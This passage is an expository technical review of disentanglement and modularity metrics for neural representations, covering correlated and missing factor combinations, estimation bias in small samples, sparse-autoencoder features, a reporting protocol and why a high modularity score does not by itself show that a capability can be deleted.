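Yao and colleagues also applied T-MEX to ISTAnt, a set of 44 videos of groups of three ants. Biologists had exposed randomly chosen ants to a treatment to measure its effect on grooming. Yao's team trained 2,400 classifiers to detect grooming, all using features from the same pretrained image network. A classifier's output should depend on the treatment only through the ants' actual behaviour. Otherwise its errors differ between treated and untreated ants and distort the estimated effect.

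Among classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, those that passed this test had smaller errors in the estimated effect than those that failed (p = 0.0047). The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the classifiers as independent although they used the same videos and features. Still, the experiment shows that conditional independence matters for estimating effects, and that accuracy alone does not establish it.

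### Nearly redundant factors and large numbers of factors

Conditional scores rely on the samples in which a factor differs from what the others predict. At 99% agreement, the two factors differ in only about 100 of 10,000 samples, and knowing s2 leaves just 0.081 bits of uncertainty about s1, so small estimation errors have a large effect. If the estimated conditional information about s2 in a copy of s1 is 0.01 bits instead of 0, CInfoM falls from 1 to 0.98 with independent factors, 0.96 at 90% agreement, and 0.78 at 99%.

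When the other factors completely determine a factor, the normaliser is zero and C is 0/0. This happens to every factor at once in Joshi and colleagues' electrical circuit if all four quantities are included as factors, because any three determine the fourth. CInfoM is then undefined for any encoder.

T-MEX can still be computed in this situation, but its score is not useful. Given the other factors, no unit can depend on a factor they already determine, so every test finds independence apart from false alarms. For a perfect encoder with four units, the tests miss all four expected dependencies and the score is 4, the same as for pure noise.

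Minimality is still defined, and each unit of the perfect encoder scores 1. To use a conditional score, a tester must remove redundant factors from the list, but the choice of which factors to keep then affects which units count as mixed.

CInfoM is also hard to estimate when there are many factors, because it requires the mutual information between a unit and all the factors jointly. Dorrell and colleagues used discrete factors for this reason, with an estimator that compares distances between neighbouring samples. Shapes3D has only six factors, but they form 480,000 combinations. In a random sample of 10,000 images, about 98% would have a combination that no other image in the sample shares, so the sample would give little evidence of how much a unit varies when all the factors stay fixed.

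Dorrell and colleagues used smaller sets. One experiment had three factors with 21 values each, or 9,261 combinations, and another used a subset of Isaac3D with 12,288 images. Minimality and sufficiency avoid this problem because each is computed from only one unit and one factor at a time. In Almudévar and Ortega's timing tests, the time needed to compute them grew almost in proportion to the number of factors.

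### Leaving out a relevant factor

Conditioning on the other factors works only if the tester has labels for all of them. Dorrell and colleagues showed this with a simulated animal that moved around a three-by-three grid and kept track of three objects. They trained a linear recurrent network to report where each object lay relative to the animal. The network updated its units at each step from their previous values and the animal's latest move. Training penalised energy use and kept the units' activity from going below zero.

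In 80% of the rooms, the objects' positions were random. In the rest, the first object was one step north-east of the second, which was one step north-east of the third. The positions were therefore correlated, but every combination could occur. When the analysis included all three objects, each unit was informative about only one of them according to the linear conditional measure. When Dorrell and colleagues left out the third object, the units that encoded it appeared to be mixed, carrying information about both of the others.

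Even a weak correlation is enough for this. An object has nine possible positions, or 3.17 bits of entropy, and knowing the position of one object gives only 0.17 bits about another. But CInfoM is based on shares rather than amounts of information. Suppose a unit encodes only the third object, and that object is missing from the list. The unit's column then contains only two small, equal amounts of information about the other two objects. The largest share is one half, so the unit scores 0, the same as a unit that fully encodes both of those objects.

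Dorrell and colleagues suggest that this error could affect studies of the brain. In the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, researchers have found neurons that seem to respond to several variables, such as position, heading and speed. Some of these neurons might respond only to a correlated variable that nobody measured. Dorrell and colleagues do not think this explains all such findings, and they cite clear evidence that some neurons combine position and velocity.

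Omitting a factor from the list can also make a mixed unit look pure. If a unit encodes s1 and an omitted independent factor, its CInfoM is 1.

Minimality can help detect both errors because its denominator includes everything in the unit. For a unit that copies the position of the missing third object, minimality is 0.17/3.17, or about 0.05. A value this low means no single listed factor explains much of the unit. If the listed factors together also explain little of it, the tester should look for a missing factor, or for noise, before concluding that the unit is mixed.

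## When some combinations of factors never occur

If a combination of factor values never occurs, the data contain no evidence of how a unit responds to it, and a better formula can't make up for that. Correlation between factors also makes some combinations rare, but a conditional score can still use the few examples of those.

### A mixed unit that looks pure

In the running example's third distribution, "both yes" never occurs and the other three combinations each make up a third of the data. Suppose an encoder copies each factor into its own unit. The normalised information between a unit and the factor it doesn't copy is 0.252/0.918 = 0.274, which gives these scores:

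| Score | "Both yes" missing | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Modularity score | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| InfoM | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| CInfoM | 1 | 1 |

The pairwise scores fall less than at 90% agreement because the factors share fewer bits. CInfoM gives the right answer in both cases. But with "both yes" missing, it would also give a score of 1 to an encoder that mixes the factors, such as one with a unit that is on when s1 is "yes" and s2 is "no".

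| s1 | s2 | Copy of s1 | "s1 and not s2" | Occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | yes |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 | yes |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 | never |

The second unit depends on both factors, yet it equals the copy of s1 on every example. Any score computed from these examples, including CInfoM, DCI, minimality and T-MEX, must therefore be the same for both units. More samples from the same distribution wouldn't distinguish them.

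This happens with other units too. Two yes/no factors allow 16 yes/no units, which form eight pairs with identical outputs on the three combinations that occur. Six of the 16 units depend on at most one factor, and each is paired with a unit that depends on both. For example, the unit that is always off is paired with "s1 and s2". The rule for inactive units would remove "s1 and s2" before scoring because it never fires on these data, even though it would fire if "both yes" occurred.

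A mixed unit can go undetected in this way only if the second factor affects it solely in the missing combinations. A unit equal to s1 + 0.2·s2 changes with s2 whenever s1 is "no", so a conditional score would detect the mixing.

The hidden dependence matters if "both yes" was only missing from the tester's data and can occur where the network will run, because the two units will behave differently the first time it does. If the combination is impossible there too, the units are interchangeable.

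A sample can also lack combinations that the distribution allows. Two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.9 can take any pair of values, but fewer than one example in 250,000 has the first factor more than one standard deviation above its average and the second more than one below. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no such example, so the tester is in the same position as if the combination were impossible.

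### How missing combinations affect training

Missing combinations can also cause a network to mix factors in the first place. Dorrell and colleagues studied networks whose unit activities, like the firing rates of neurons, can't be negative, and whose training penalises activity and large weights.

Units mix factors because this can reduce their activity. Suppose two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1 and average 0. A unit that encodes one of them must add a constant of 1 to avoid going below zero, and a constant b adds b² to the unit's average squared activity. The constants for two separate units therefore add 1² + 1² = 2 to the activity from the signal itself. A single unit that encodes the sum of the factors needs a constant of 2 if both can be −1 at once. This adds 4, so separate units use less activity. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, a constant of 1.2 is enough and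 adds only 1.44, so mixing uses less. Mixing has this advantage only when the constant is below √2, or about 1.41, so excluding just the combinations nearest to (−1, −1) is not enough.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the exact version of this condition on linear autoencoders. In one demonstration, removing a single critical data point turned the best code from modular to mixed. They also generated many datasets and measured how far the weights of the most mixed unit pointed away from the nearest factor. This measure uses only the network's weights, so it doesn't depend on evaluation data. The condition correctly predicted which codes would be modular, whereas the strength of the statistical dependence did not.

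They then used CInfoM to test whether the same pattern holds in non-linear networks.

| Experiment | Factors | Network |
|---|---|---|
| What-where regression | 2, with 9 values each | 25 hidden units |
| Autoencoding of sources | 3, with 21 values each | 6 units in the code |
| Isaac3D images | 6, forming 12,288 images | QLAE with 12 units |

In what-where regression, each input is a nine-by-nine image with one bright pixel. The image is divided into nine regions of nine pixels, and the network must output which region contains the bright pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"). In the second experiment, the network receives the factor values directly and must reproduce them.

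In each experiment, Dorrell and colleagues made the factors dependent in three ways: they cut corners off the joint range, added correlations that left the range intact, or removed data from the centre. To compare these fairly, they measured dependence on a common scale, where 0 means the factors are independent. For two factors, the measure is their mutual information divided by the smaller of their entropies. The running example scores 0.53 with 90% agreement and 0.27 with "both yes" missing.

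In all three experiments, removing combinations from the corners reduced CInfoM much more than the other changes did at similar levels of dependence. In the what-where task, removing more than one combination from a corner caused mixing, but removing only one did not. Removing combinations along the diagonals, from the centre out to one combination in each corner, left the units modular. These results depend on the constraints on the network. Without the limit at zero and the penalties, the what-where network mixed the factors even when they were independent.

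In describing CInfoM and these experiments, Dorrell and colleagues don't say whether they computed the score on the altered data or on the full set of combinations. If they used the altered data, the drop after corner-cutting is still evidence of mixing because, apart from estimation error, a pure unit scores 1 on any distribution for which CInfoM is defined. But some units may be more mixed than the score indicates, because it leaves out their responses to the missing corner. If they used the full set, the score includes those responses, but part of the drop may come from inputs that were absent from training. Either way, the ranking of the three changes is more reliable than the exact differences between them. Dorrell and colleagues' plots of individual units in the what-where task also show mixing after corner-cutting.

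Another experiment shows that it can matter a lot whether a combination is rare or absent. A simulated animal moved around a small grid and had to keep track of its position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was in a random place, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. As the share of rooms with fixed rewards rose, the units remained modular, even though position and reward became more dependent on each other. Individual units began to encode both only when every room had a fixed reward.

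Dorrell and colleagues use this result to explain an apparent conflict between two studies of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions. The cells continued to encode position alone in a study that included periods with randomly placed rewards, but they also became sensitive to rewards in a study that kept the possible reward positions fixed for the day.

Very rare combinations can have the same effect as absent ones if the network's output need not be exact. The theory assumes that the network reproduces every factor perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error in exchange for lower activity, the network ignored very improbable combinations, so these no longer kept the code modular.

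### Factors that determine one another

A functional constraint usually rules out far more than one corner of the grid of combinations. In Joshi and colleagues' electrical circuit, temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance. If temperature and current each take ten values, resistance also takes ten. Temperature, current and resistance then have 1,000 conceivable combinations, of which only 100 can occur.

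Joshi and colleagues define the **effective dimensionality** of a list of factors as the number of factors minus the number of independent constraints. The circuit has four factors and two constraints, so its effective dimensionality is 2. A two-unit encoder that keeps only temperature and current loses no information, because these determine the other two factors. A two-unit encoder that keeps only temperature and resistance loses the current. A score for how completely an encoder captures the factors should be perfect for the first encoder and lower for the second.

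To test this, they built encoders that copy some of ten factors and omit the rest. The table shows the results for encoders that omit one factor.

| Omitted factor | Information lost | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the others | yes | 1 | about 0.9 |
| Cube of one other factor | no | 1 | close to 1 |
| Function of two other factors | no | 1 | lower, as if information were lost |

MCC scores only the factors matched to a unit, so it would be 1 even if the encoder kept only one of ten factors. R² correctly treats the cube as redundant but fails when the omitted factor depends on two others.

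Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects this second kind of redundancy. For R², however, the limitation is the predictor. The remaining factors determine the omitted one exactly, so a flexible enough predictor with enough data would recover it. Joshi and colleagues' non-linear predictor recovered the cube but not the function of two factors. A linear predictor would do worse on both. For example, it explains 60% of the variance in the cube of a Gaussian factor with mean zero, and none of the variance in the product of two independent factors with mean zero.

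DCI's disentanglement score D cannot replace R² here. Joshi and colleagues prove that, if the factors are independent and the encoder copies only some of them, D approaches 1 as the sample grows. No unit helps predict an omitted factor, so that factor has zero importance and does not affect the weighted average.

D can also be too low for a perfect encoder. Suppose s2 is the cube of s1 and each factor has its own unit. Either unit alone can predict both factors, so a flexible predictor may divide the importance between the two units. With five factors and an equal division, these units score 1 − log₅ 2 = 0.57 each, and D is 0.83. With 20 factors, D is 0.98. In the experiments, the dip also shrank as the number of factors grew from five to 20, but it didn't vanish. Lasso avoids the dip if s1 is Gaussian, because a linear model predicts each factor best from its own unit alone.

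MIG is affected more than D. The two units are equally informative about both linked factors, so the gaps for those factors are zero, and MIG can't exceed 0.6 with five factors.

A constraint also makes some units impossible to tell apart. A unit that reads the voltage directly and a unit that multiplies current by resistance give the same output in every state the circuit can reach. Collecting more measurements can't distinguish them, because Ohm's law excludes the states in which they would differ.

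### Supplying the missing combinations

When a missing combination is possible, the direct remedy is to collect or generate examples of it, and not many are needed. Suppose an encoder's two units are "s1 and not s2" and "s2 and not s1". With "both yes" missing, its CInfoM is 1. If "both yes" makes up 1% of the data and the other combinations are equally common, CInfoM falls to 0.82. It falls to 0.30 at 10%, and to 0 when all four combinations are equally common. The encoder that copies the factors scores 1 in all these cases.

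Some combinations of factors are hard to obtain. CANDLE, a set of realistic rendered images, has no large objects in some indoor scenes because they wouldn't fit. A tester could paste a large object into one of these scenes, but the edited image might differ from ordinary images in other ways that affect the units' responses.

Another approach is to intervene on the factors, which means setting their values directly instead of observing the values that happen to occur together. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, based their **interventional robustness score** on this idea. It measures how far a unit can move when the factor it encodes stays the same. For a given unit and factor:

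1. Fix the factor at one value and find the unit's average while the other factors vary.
2. Set the other factors to each possible combination of values in turn. Record the largest distance between the unit's value and the average from step 1.
3. Repeat for every value of the fixed factor, and average these largest distances, weighted by how often each value occurs.
4. Divide by the unit's largest distance from its overall average when all factors can vary, and subtract the result from 1.

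The unit's score is the highest result over all the factors it might encode. The score is 1 if the unit's value never changes while its factor is fixed. If the input contains noise, steps 2 and 4 use the unit's average value for each combination.

Suppose the tester can set s1 and s2 freely, and each is "yes" half the time. For the unit "s1 and not s2", when s1 is fixed at "yes", the unit averages 0.5, and setting s2 moves it 0.5 away from that average. When s1 is fixed at "no", the unit stays at 0. The average distance is 0.25, and the largest distance from the unit's overall average of 0.25 is 0.75, so the score is 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 0.67. The score is almost the same if "both yes" makes up only 1% of the data, because it is based on the worst case, however rare. CInfoM ranges from 0.82 to 0 for the same unit.

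Worst-case measures can reveal problems that pairwise scores miss. Suter and colleagues examined 50 units from five models trained on images of simple shapes. One unit's value varied almost linearly with the shape's size. The unit ranked in the top third for modularity by mutual information and in the top 18% by DCI's measure. But changing the shape's position or orientation could also shift its value considerably, so it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness.

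Suter and colleagues also show how to estimate the score from existing data without intervening. Their method corrects for correlation by giving less weight to examples whose factor values often occur together, but it can only use combinations that occur. When "both yes" is missing, "s1 and not s2" again gets the same score as a copy of s1. The weights are also wrong in this case, since those for s1 = "yes" add up to 2/3 instead of 1. If the tester rescales them, both units score 1.

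The estimate also assumes that no factor causes another, although factors may share a common cause. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, object to using the score where this assumption fails. One of their datasets shows a pendulum and a light, which together determine where the pendulum's shadow falls. They argue that a change in a cause must change the representation of its effect, so the score would penalise a model for learning the physics correctly.

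This objection is right about a test that moves the light and lets the shadow follow. But the definition requires the tester to keep the shadow fixed while moving the light, and a unit that encodes only the shadow's position would then stay the same and score 1. This test is hard to carry out because, in a real scene, the shadow can stay in place only if the pendulum moves to compensate. Changing the light alone would require an artificial image with the shadow in a physically impossible place. The reweighted estimate does not solve this problem, because it does not give the effect of an intervention when one factor causes another.

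Ong and colleagues did use the robustness score on CANDLE, whose factors don't cause one another. Their model scored 0.80 for robustness but 0.02 for MIG. A model can score high on the first and low on the second because its units can be stable even if none of them carries a factor much better than all the others. The robustness score also can't evaluate the model on large objects in the scenes where they never appear.

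### Factorised support

The missing-corner example suggests requiring evaluation data to have factorised support, meaning that every combination of the factors' individual values occurs. This requirement is weaker than independence. Factors that agree 90% of the time meet it, but factors that are never both "yes" do not. Roth and colleagues used this condition as a training goal, and note that Wang and Jordan had arrived at it independently in 2021 from work on causality.

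A conditional score also requires factorised support. If every combination occurs and the factors alone determine a unit's value, the unit's conditional information about a factor is zero exactly when changing that factor never changes the unit's value. This holds however strongly the factors are correlated, provided the sample is large enough to include the rare combinations. If some combinations are missing, the conditional information can be zero even though the unit depends on the factor.

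Roth and colleagues look only at pairs of factors, which is a reasonable compromise for training but isn't enough to show that a unit encodes a single factor. Suppose s1 and s2 are independent fair coins and s3 is "yes" exactly when they differ. Each pair of factors takes all four combinations of values, so the data pass the pairwise check. But only four of the eight combinations of all three factors occur, and a unit that copies s3 is indistinguishable from one that computes it from s1 and s2.

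## Sample size, number of units and choice of unit

The calculations so far mostly used exact probabilities, but a tester has to estimate them from a sample. With few examples or many units, estimation errors can be larger than the real differences between encoders.

### Estimating mutual information

If a unit and a factor each take a few discrete values, a tester can count how often each pair of values occurs and use the proportions as probabilities. A continuous unit needs an extra step, usually sorting its values into bins. Carbonneau and colleagues note that most public implementations use bins. Yang and colleagues still did in 2026, with 20 bins holding equal numbers of examples.

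Badly placed bins lose information. In one of Carbonneau and colleagues' tests, each unit was a steep, non-linear function of one factor. Most examples fell into the middle few equal-width bins, so many scores dropped even though the code was perfect. Bins with equal numbers of examples avoid this as long as the unit's value always rises with the factor.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite error. If every bin holds a single example, each bin contains only one value of the factor, and even a noise unit seems to determine the factor completely. A single bin for all examples always gives zero information. Carbonneau and colleagues reverse these two extremes, which is wrong for an estimate based on counts.

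Hsu and colleagues computed InfoM and InfoC for three models with different binning strategies. The scores changed drastically, and there was no clear way to choose between the strategies. They therefore use a nearest-neighbour method known as KSG, after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For a continuous unit and a discrete factor, it works roughly as follows:

1. For each example, look at the other examples with the same factor value and find the one whose unit value is k-th closest.
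2. Count how many examples with any factor value lie within that distance.
3. Compare the two numbers. If the count is barely above k, nearly all the neighbours share the factor value and the unit is informative. If the count is what the factor's overall frequencies predict, the unit is uninformative.

The estimate is an average over all examples. Hsu and colleagues set k to 3, but the scores hardly changed with k. Their own model, QLAE, has discrete units, so the estimate needs only counting.

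Estimating mutual information from counts overestimates it in small samples. Suppose a unit and a factor are independent fair coins and the tester has two examples. A quarter of the time, both the unit and the factor differ between the examples, so the unit seems to determine the factor and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0. The average estimate is 0.25 bits, but the true value is 0.

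For an independent unit and factor with a and b possible values, the average error with n examples is about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

provided most pairs of values occur several times. This can make a perfect encoder look mixed. Take six independent factors with ten values each, and an encoder that copies each into its own unit. With 300 examples, every unit seems to carry about 0.2 bits about each of the other five factors, and InfoM is about 0.7 instead of 1. With 10,000 examples it is 0.99.

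### Scores for pure noise

Joshi and colleagues tested what the scores do when the units are random numbers unrelated to the factors. Their theory for the mean correlation coefficient, MCC, starts from a single pair. Across n examples, the correlation between an unrelated unit and factor varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. But MCC uses the best match for each factor, and the largest of m such correlations is about

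√(2 ln m / n)

The number of factors hardly matters, because MCC averages over them. The table compares this formula with the observed scores when there were as many units as factors.

| Units per example (m/n) | Formula | Observed MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many units as examples. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between the observed scores and the formula's to approximations that are loose in small samples, but it seems too large for that. The formula column corresponds to ten units, so the 0.83 would come from 20 examples, for which noise should score about 0.4. The observed scores are close to what noise would get on a fifth of the examples, which is the share they hold out to test predictors, though they don't describe doing this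 for MCC.

The discrepancy matters for large models. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio m/n governs the problem and that MCC is unreliable when this ratio exceeds 0.1. In their formula, however, m appears only inside a logarithm. A layer with 4,096 units and 8,192 examples also has a ratio of 0.5, but the formula gives only 0.05. For the same layer, it gives 0.24 with 300 examples and 0.41 with 100. Widening the layer to 65,536 units at 300 examples raises the figure only to 0.27. The number of examples is therefore a better guide than the ratio.

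The formula is too optimistic when concepts occur rarely and units are rarely active. If a concept occurs in three of 300 texts and a unit happens to be active in only one text, which is among those three, their correlation is 0.58. With thousands of units, such coincidences are likely.

The effect of noise varied among the other scores. R² stayed near zero because Joshi and colleagues measured it on held-out examples. DCI's disentanglement score D rose moderately when there were many units per example, and MIG and InfoM were also clearly above zero. With only 50 examples, MIG and InfoM were often undefined. Joshi and colleagues recommend at least 500 examples for scores based on predictors or information.

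More data does not correct the InfoM and modularity scores of noise units, because both scores divide by the unit's own information about the factors. For a noise unit, every mutual information estimate is pure error, and these errors shrink together as the sample grows, so their ratios stay about the same on average. With eight independent yes/no factors, a yes/no noise unit has an average InfoM of about 0.35 and an average modularity score of about 0.90, whether there are a thousand examples or a million.

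### More units than factors

Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of units while keeping the number of independent factors at five and the number of examples at 1,000. One encoder mixed the factors thoroughly, with every unit a weighted sum of them, yet its D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

A likely reason is that some random mixtures are nearly pure by chance. If each unit is a random direction in the plane of two factors, the unit closest to a given factor's axis is on average 22.5 degrees away with three units but only 4.3 degrees away with 20. A predictor can rely on the purest units, and D gives the rest little weight, so the high score describes the few units the predictor uses even though most of the code is mixed.

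MCC can also be too low. Joshi and colleagues built a modular encoder that spreads each factor over several units, such as a sine and a cosine. Its MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to 0.65 with ten, because no single unit was enough to recover a factor, while D stayed near 1. All the main scores stayed the same only when the extra units simply copied the factors.

Language models have far more units per concept than the models in these tests. A layer with 4,096 units and four labelled concepts has about 1,000 units per concept, and there may be only a few hundred labelled examples. The table below shows how three scores change with size. The first row matches Hsu and colleagues' evaluation on Shapes3D. The MCC column uses the formula above. The InfoE column is for numerical factors, and the InfoC column assumes yes/no factors and units, with one unit copying each factor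 and all the others unrelated to it.

| Units | Examples | MCC of noise | InfoE of noise | InfoC of a perfectly compact code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 4,096 | 300 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.09 |

InfoE reaches 1 for noise because Hsu and colleagues fit and score their linear models on the same examples, with no penalty on the weights. This is harmless with 12 units, but a linear model with more units than examples can fit any set of labels perfectly. The tester must therefore score the predictor on new examples when the layer is large.

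InfoC fails because the tiny errors from 4,095 unrelated units add up. With 300 examples, these units seem to carry almost 10 bits in total about a factor with only 1 bit of entropy.

### What counts as a unit in a language model

In the image benchmarks, the units are the few dimensions of the model's latent code. In a language model, the tester has to choose the units, and the same layer can score very differently depending on the choice.

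**A neuron**, or more generally one coordinate of a layer's activity, is the simplest choice of unit. It needs no extra training, but concepts may not line up with the coordinates. Mueller and colleagues found that disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for sparse-autoencoder features but not for the original coordinates of the same models.

**An attention head** is a component that moves information between positions in the text. It outputs a long list of numbers, so treating a head as one unit means scoring those numbers as a group. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) scores groups of coordinates in models of video, audio and time series, using a version of DCI that measures whether each group affects only one factor. Larger groups tend to make a code look more compact and less modular. For example, a head is mixed if it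 contains one unit that encodes only sentiment and another that encodes only tense.

A direction is a weighted sum of coordinates. If the tester can choose any directions as units, even a rotated code can become perfectly modular. A linear probe uses labels to find a direction for one concept, so a high modularity score for probes shows that suitable directions exist, not that the model keeps the concepts in separate neurons or heads.

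A sparse-autoencoder feature is a unit that a second network has learned, usually without labels. One concept is often split over many features. Suppose half of all sentences are positive, and ten features each respond to a different tenth of the positive sentences, chosen independently of all other factors. Each feature carries 0.05 bits about sentiment and none about anything else. The code is perfectly modular, but its MIG is 0 because the two most informative features carry equal information about sentiment.

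Mueller and colleagues found that concepts were split across several features, using 1,007 test sentences. Completeness was low, and probes generally needed about ten features per concept before their accuracy levelled off. The high disentanglement (D) scores are weaker evidence that each feature encodes a single concept, because there were only four concepts and many features, and D can rise with the number of units even when individual units mix concepts.

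*AlignSAE* (2025) reports a MIG of 0.000 for a standard sparse autoencoder on six concepts, and 0.173 for a version trained with labels to give each concept its own unit. On a harder task with 20 relations, the scores were 0.004 and 0.035. These results show that supervision made the code more compact, but not whether it made it more modular.

Sparsity also makes estimation harder. In the publicly available autoencoder that Mueller and colleagues used for Pythia-70M, 99.8% of feature values were zero, so an average feature would be nonzero on only about two examples in 1,000. With most examples tied at zero, the values can't be split into equal-sized bins, and a basic nearest-neighbour method gets distances of zero. Treating each feature as on or off avoids both problems but discards how strongly it responds.

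Testers must also decide how to combine a feature's values on a text's many tokens (words or parts of words) into one value, and they often take the maximum. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, for rare features that fire independently at each token, the information this maximum carries about a label grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Suppose a feature fires on 0.2% of tokens in texts with the label and 0.1% in others, and half the texts have the label. The feature's value on one token gives about 0.0001 bits of information about the label, and its maximum over 100 tokens gives about 0.01 bits. A score based on mutual information, such as MIG, may therefore differ between short and long texts even if the feature is the same.

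### How correlated concepts change the features

Correlation can also affect what a sparse autoencoder learns. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in *Feature Hedging* with two concepts, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. Their autoencoder had only one unit, so it could not represent both concepts separately.

When the concepts occurred independently, the unit learned only the first. When the second occurred only together with the first, in a fifth of those cases, the unit also included some of the second. A simplified calculation shows why. If the unit adds a fixed amount ε of the second concept whenever the first is present, the average squared error for the second is

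0.8ε² + 0.2(1 − ε)²

The reconstruction error is smallest at ε = 0.2, so a slightly mixed unit reconstructs the data better than a pure one. In the trained autoencoder, the second concept's share of the unit was about a quarter of the first's. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing **hedging**.

Weaker positive correlation also caused hedging, but a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented it. Negative correlation made the unit subtract some of the second concept, and the penalty didn't help. With two units, the autoencoder separated correlated concepts correctly.

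However, extra units can cause a different problem, called **absorption**, when one concept is a special case of another. For example, a feature for US cities may fail to fire on New York because a separate New York feature fires instead. If the list of factors includes both "US city" and "New York", the general feature is mixed-selective because its response depends on both.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real models by adding 64 units to autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and continuing training. The old units should have shifted along the new units' directions if they had contained parts of concepts that the new units took over. The researchers subtracted the shift along random directions and compared the result with that of an autoencoder trained for equally long without new units. The shift was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 units or fewer, but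 it didn't reach zero even with 65,536. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't identify which concepts the old units mixed, but it agrees with the simple model.

A tester who compares autoencoders of different widths is therefore comparing different kinds of error as well as different numbers of units.

### A reporting protocol

Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random encoder of the same size, and Carbonneau and colleagues recommend separate scores for each property and each factor. These recommendations and the problems above suggest the following protocol for a large model.

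1. **Define the units.** State the layer, the type of unit, any grouping, and how a text with many tokens becomes one value. Give the number of units and how many are active in the test data.
2. **Describe the factors' joint distribution.** Report the number of examples for each combination of values, or for each pair of factors if there are too many combinations. List missing combinations and any factors that determine one another. If possible, add scores on a balanced selection of the data.
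3. **Choose units and score them on different examples.** Suppose a tester picks the best of 4,096 noise units on one half of 300 examples and measures its correlation on the other half. The average absolute correlation falls to about 0.07, from about 0.24 when the tester uses all 300 for both steps. Predictors, probes and groups chosen with the help of labels need the same separation.
4. **Run two baselines.** For the first, shuffle the examples' complete lists of factor values, so that each list belongs to the wrong example. This breaks every link between units and factors but keeps the correlations within each set, and the resulting score shows what chance alone produces. For the second, use an untrained encoder of the same size. Mueller and colleagues included a randomly initialised sparse autoencoder, which still receives the language model's activity and so shows how much of a score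 comes from training the autoencoder.
5. **Match the number of units.** Compare encoders of equal width, or score random subsets of equal size. A sparse autoencoder with many features and a layer with fewer neurons are not directly comparable on D, MIG or InfoC.
6. **Report several scores and their settings.** Include a modularity score, a compactness score and prediction accuracy on held-out examples, and a conditional score if the factors are correlated and the sample is large enough. Give results for each factor, since an average can hide a pair that the model mixes.
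7. **Show the uncertainty.** Repeat the calculation on different samples and with other reasonable settings for the bins, neighbours or predictor. If the ranking of two encoders changes, the data do not support a claim that one is more modular.

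## Why a high score does not by itself certify that a capability can be deleted

A developer who wants to delete a capability might reason as follows: a group of units, U, scores as perfectly modular for factor k, so disabling U will remove capability k and leave the others intact. But a modularity score only describes what the units carry. The conclusion also depends on six premises:

1. U holds every copy of the network's information about k.
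2. Nothing that remains after the deletion predicts k.
3. The network uses the information in U.
4. No other computation needs U.
5. The evaluation data cover the cases that matter.
6. The labelled factor and the capability are the same thing.

Each premise can fail in a network small enough to check by hand. Most of the networks below have to report two yes/no factors, s1 and s2, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Each factor is 1 half the time, so guessing its value is right 50% of the time. The factors are independent unless stated otherwise.

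### Spare copies

Suppose units 1 and 2 both copy s1, unit 3 copies s2, and the network outputs "yes" for s1 if unit 1 or unit 2 is on. All three units are perfectly modular, so InfoM and CInfoM are both 1. Yet disabling unit 1 does not change the output, because unit 2 is on in the same cases.

Real networks have a lot of this redundancy. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. In a layer of 500 units, they had to disable about 250 of the most informative ones before the network could no longer classify the photographs, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that disabling two units together often does more damage than the combined damage from disabling each alone. Ridgeway and Mozer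 consider redundancy an advantage because it gives training many equivalent solutions to find.

Brains also have backups. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover in time for the movement.

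A compactness score detects simple duplicates. In the three-unit network, for example, the mutual information gap for s1 is 0. A high sufficiency score does not show that a capability can be deleted, because sufficiency measures whether a unit contains everything about a factor, whereas deletion requires that the other units contain nothing about it.

Compactness scores can also miss a copy that is spread over several units. If unit 1 copies s1, unit 2 copies s2 and unit 3 is on when the factors differ, MIG is 1. But with unit 1 disabled, units 2 and 3 together still determine s1. A better check is to train a flexible predictor of s1 on all the units outside U, much as Mahon and colleagues do when they look for hidden encodings. If the factors are independent, the predictor should do no better than guessing on new examples.

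### What the other factors give away

If the factors are correlated, that predictor will beat guessing even when no copy of s1 remains. Suppose s1 and s2 agree 90% of the time and each has its own unit. After the developer deletes the s1 unit, the predictor can still get s1 right 90% of the time from the s2 unit. No encoder can avoid this limit, because it comes from the data. Any code that preserves s2 also preserves the 0.531 bits that s2 carries about s1.

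*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a more general bound. Let x be the original representation and z what remains after the erasure. Then

I(z; s1) ≥ I(z; x) − H(x|s1)

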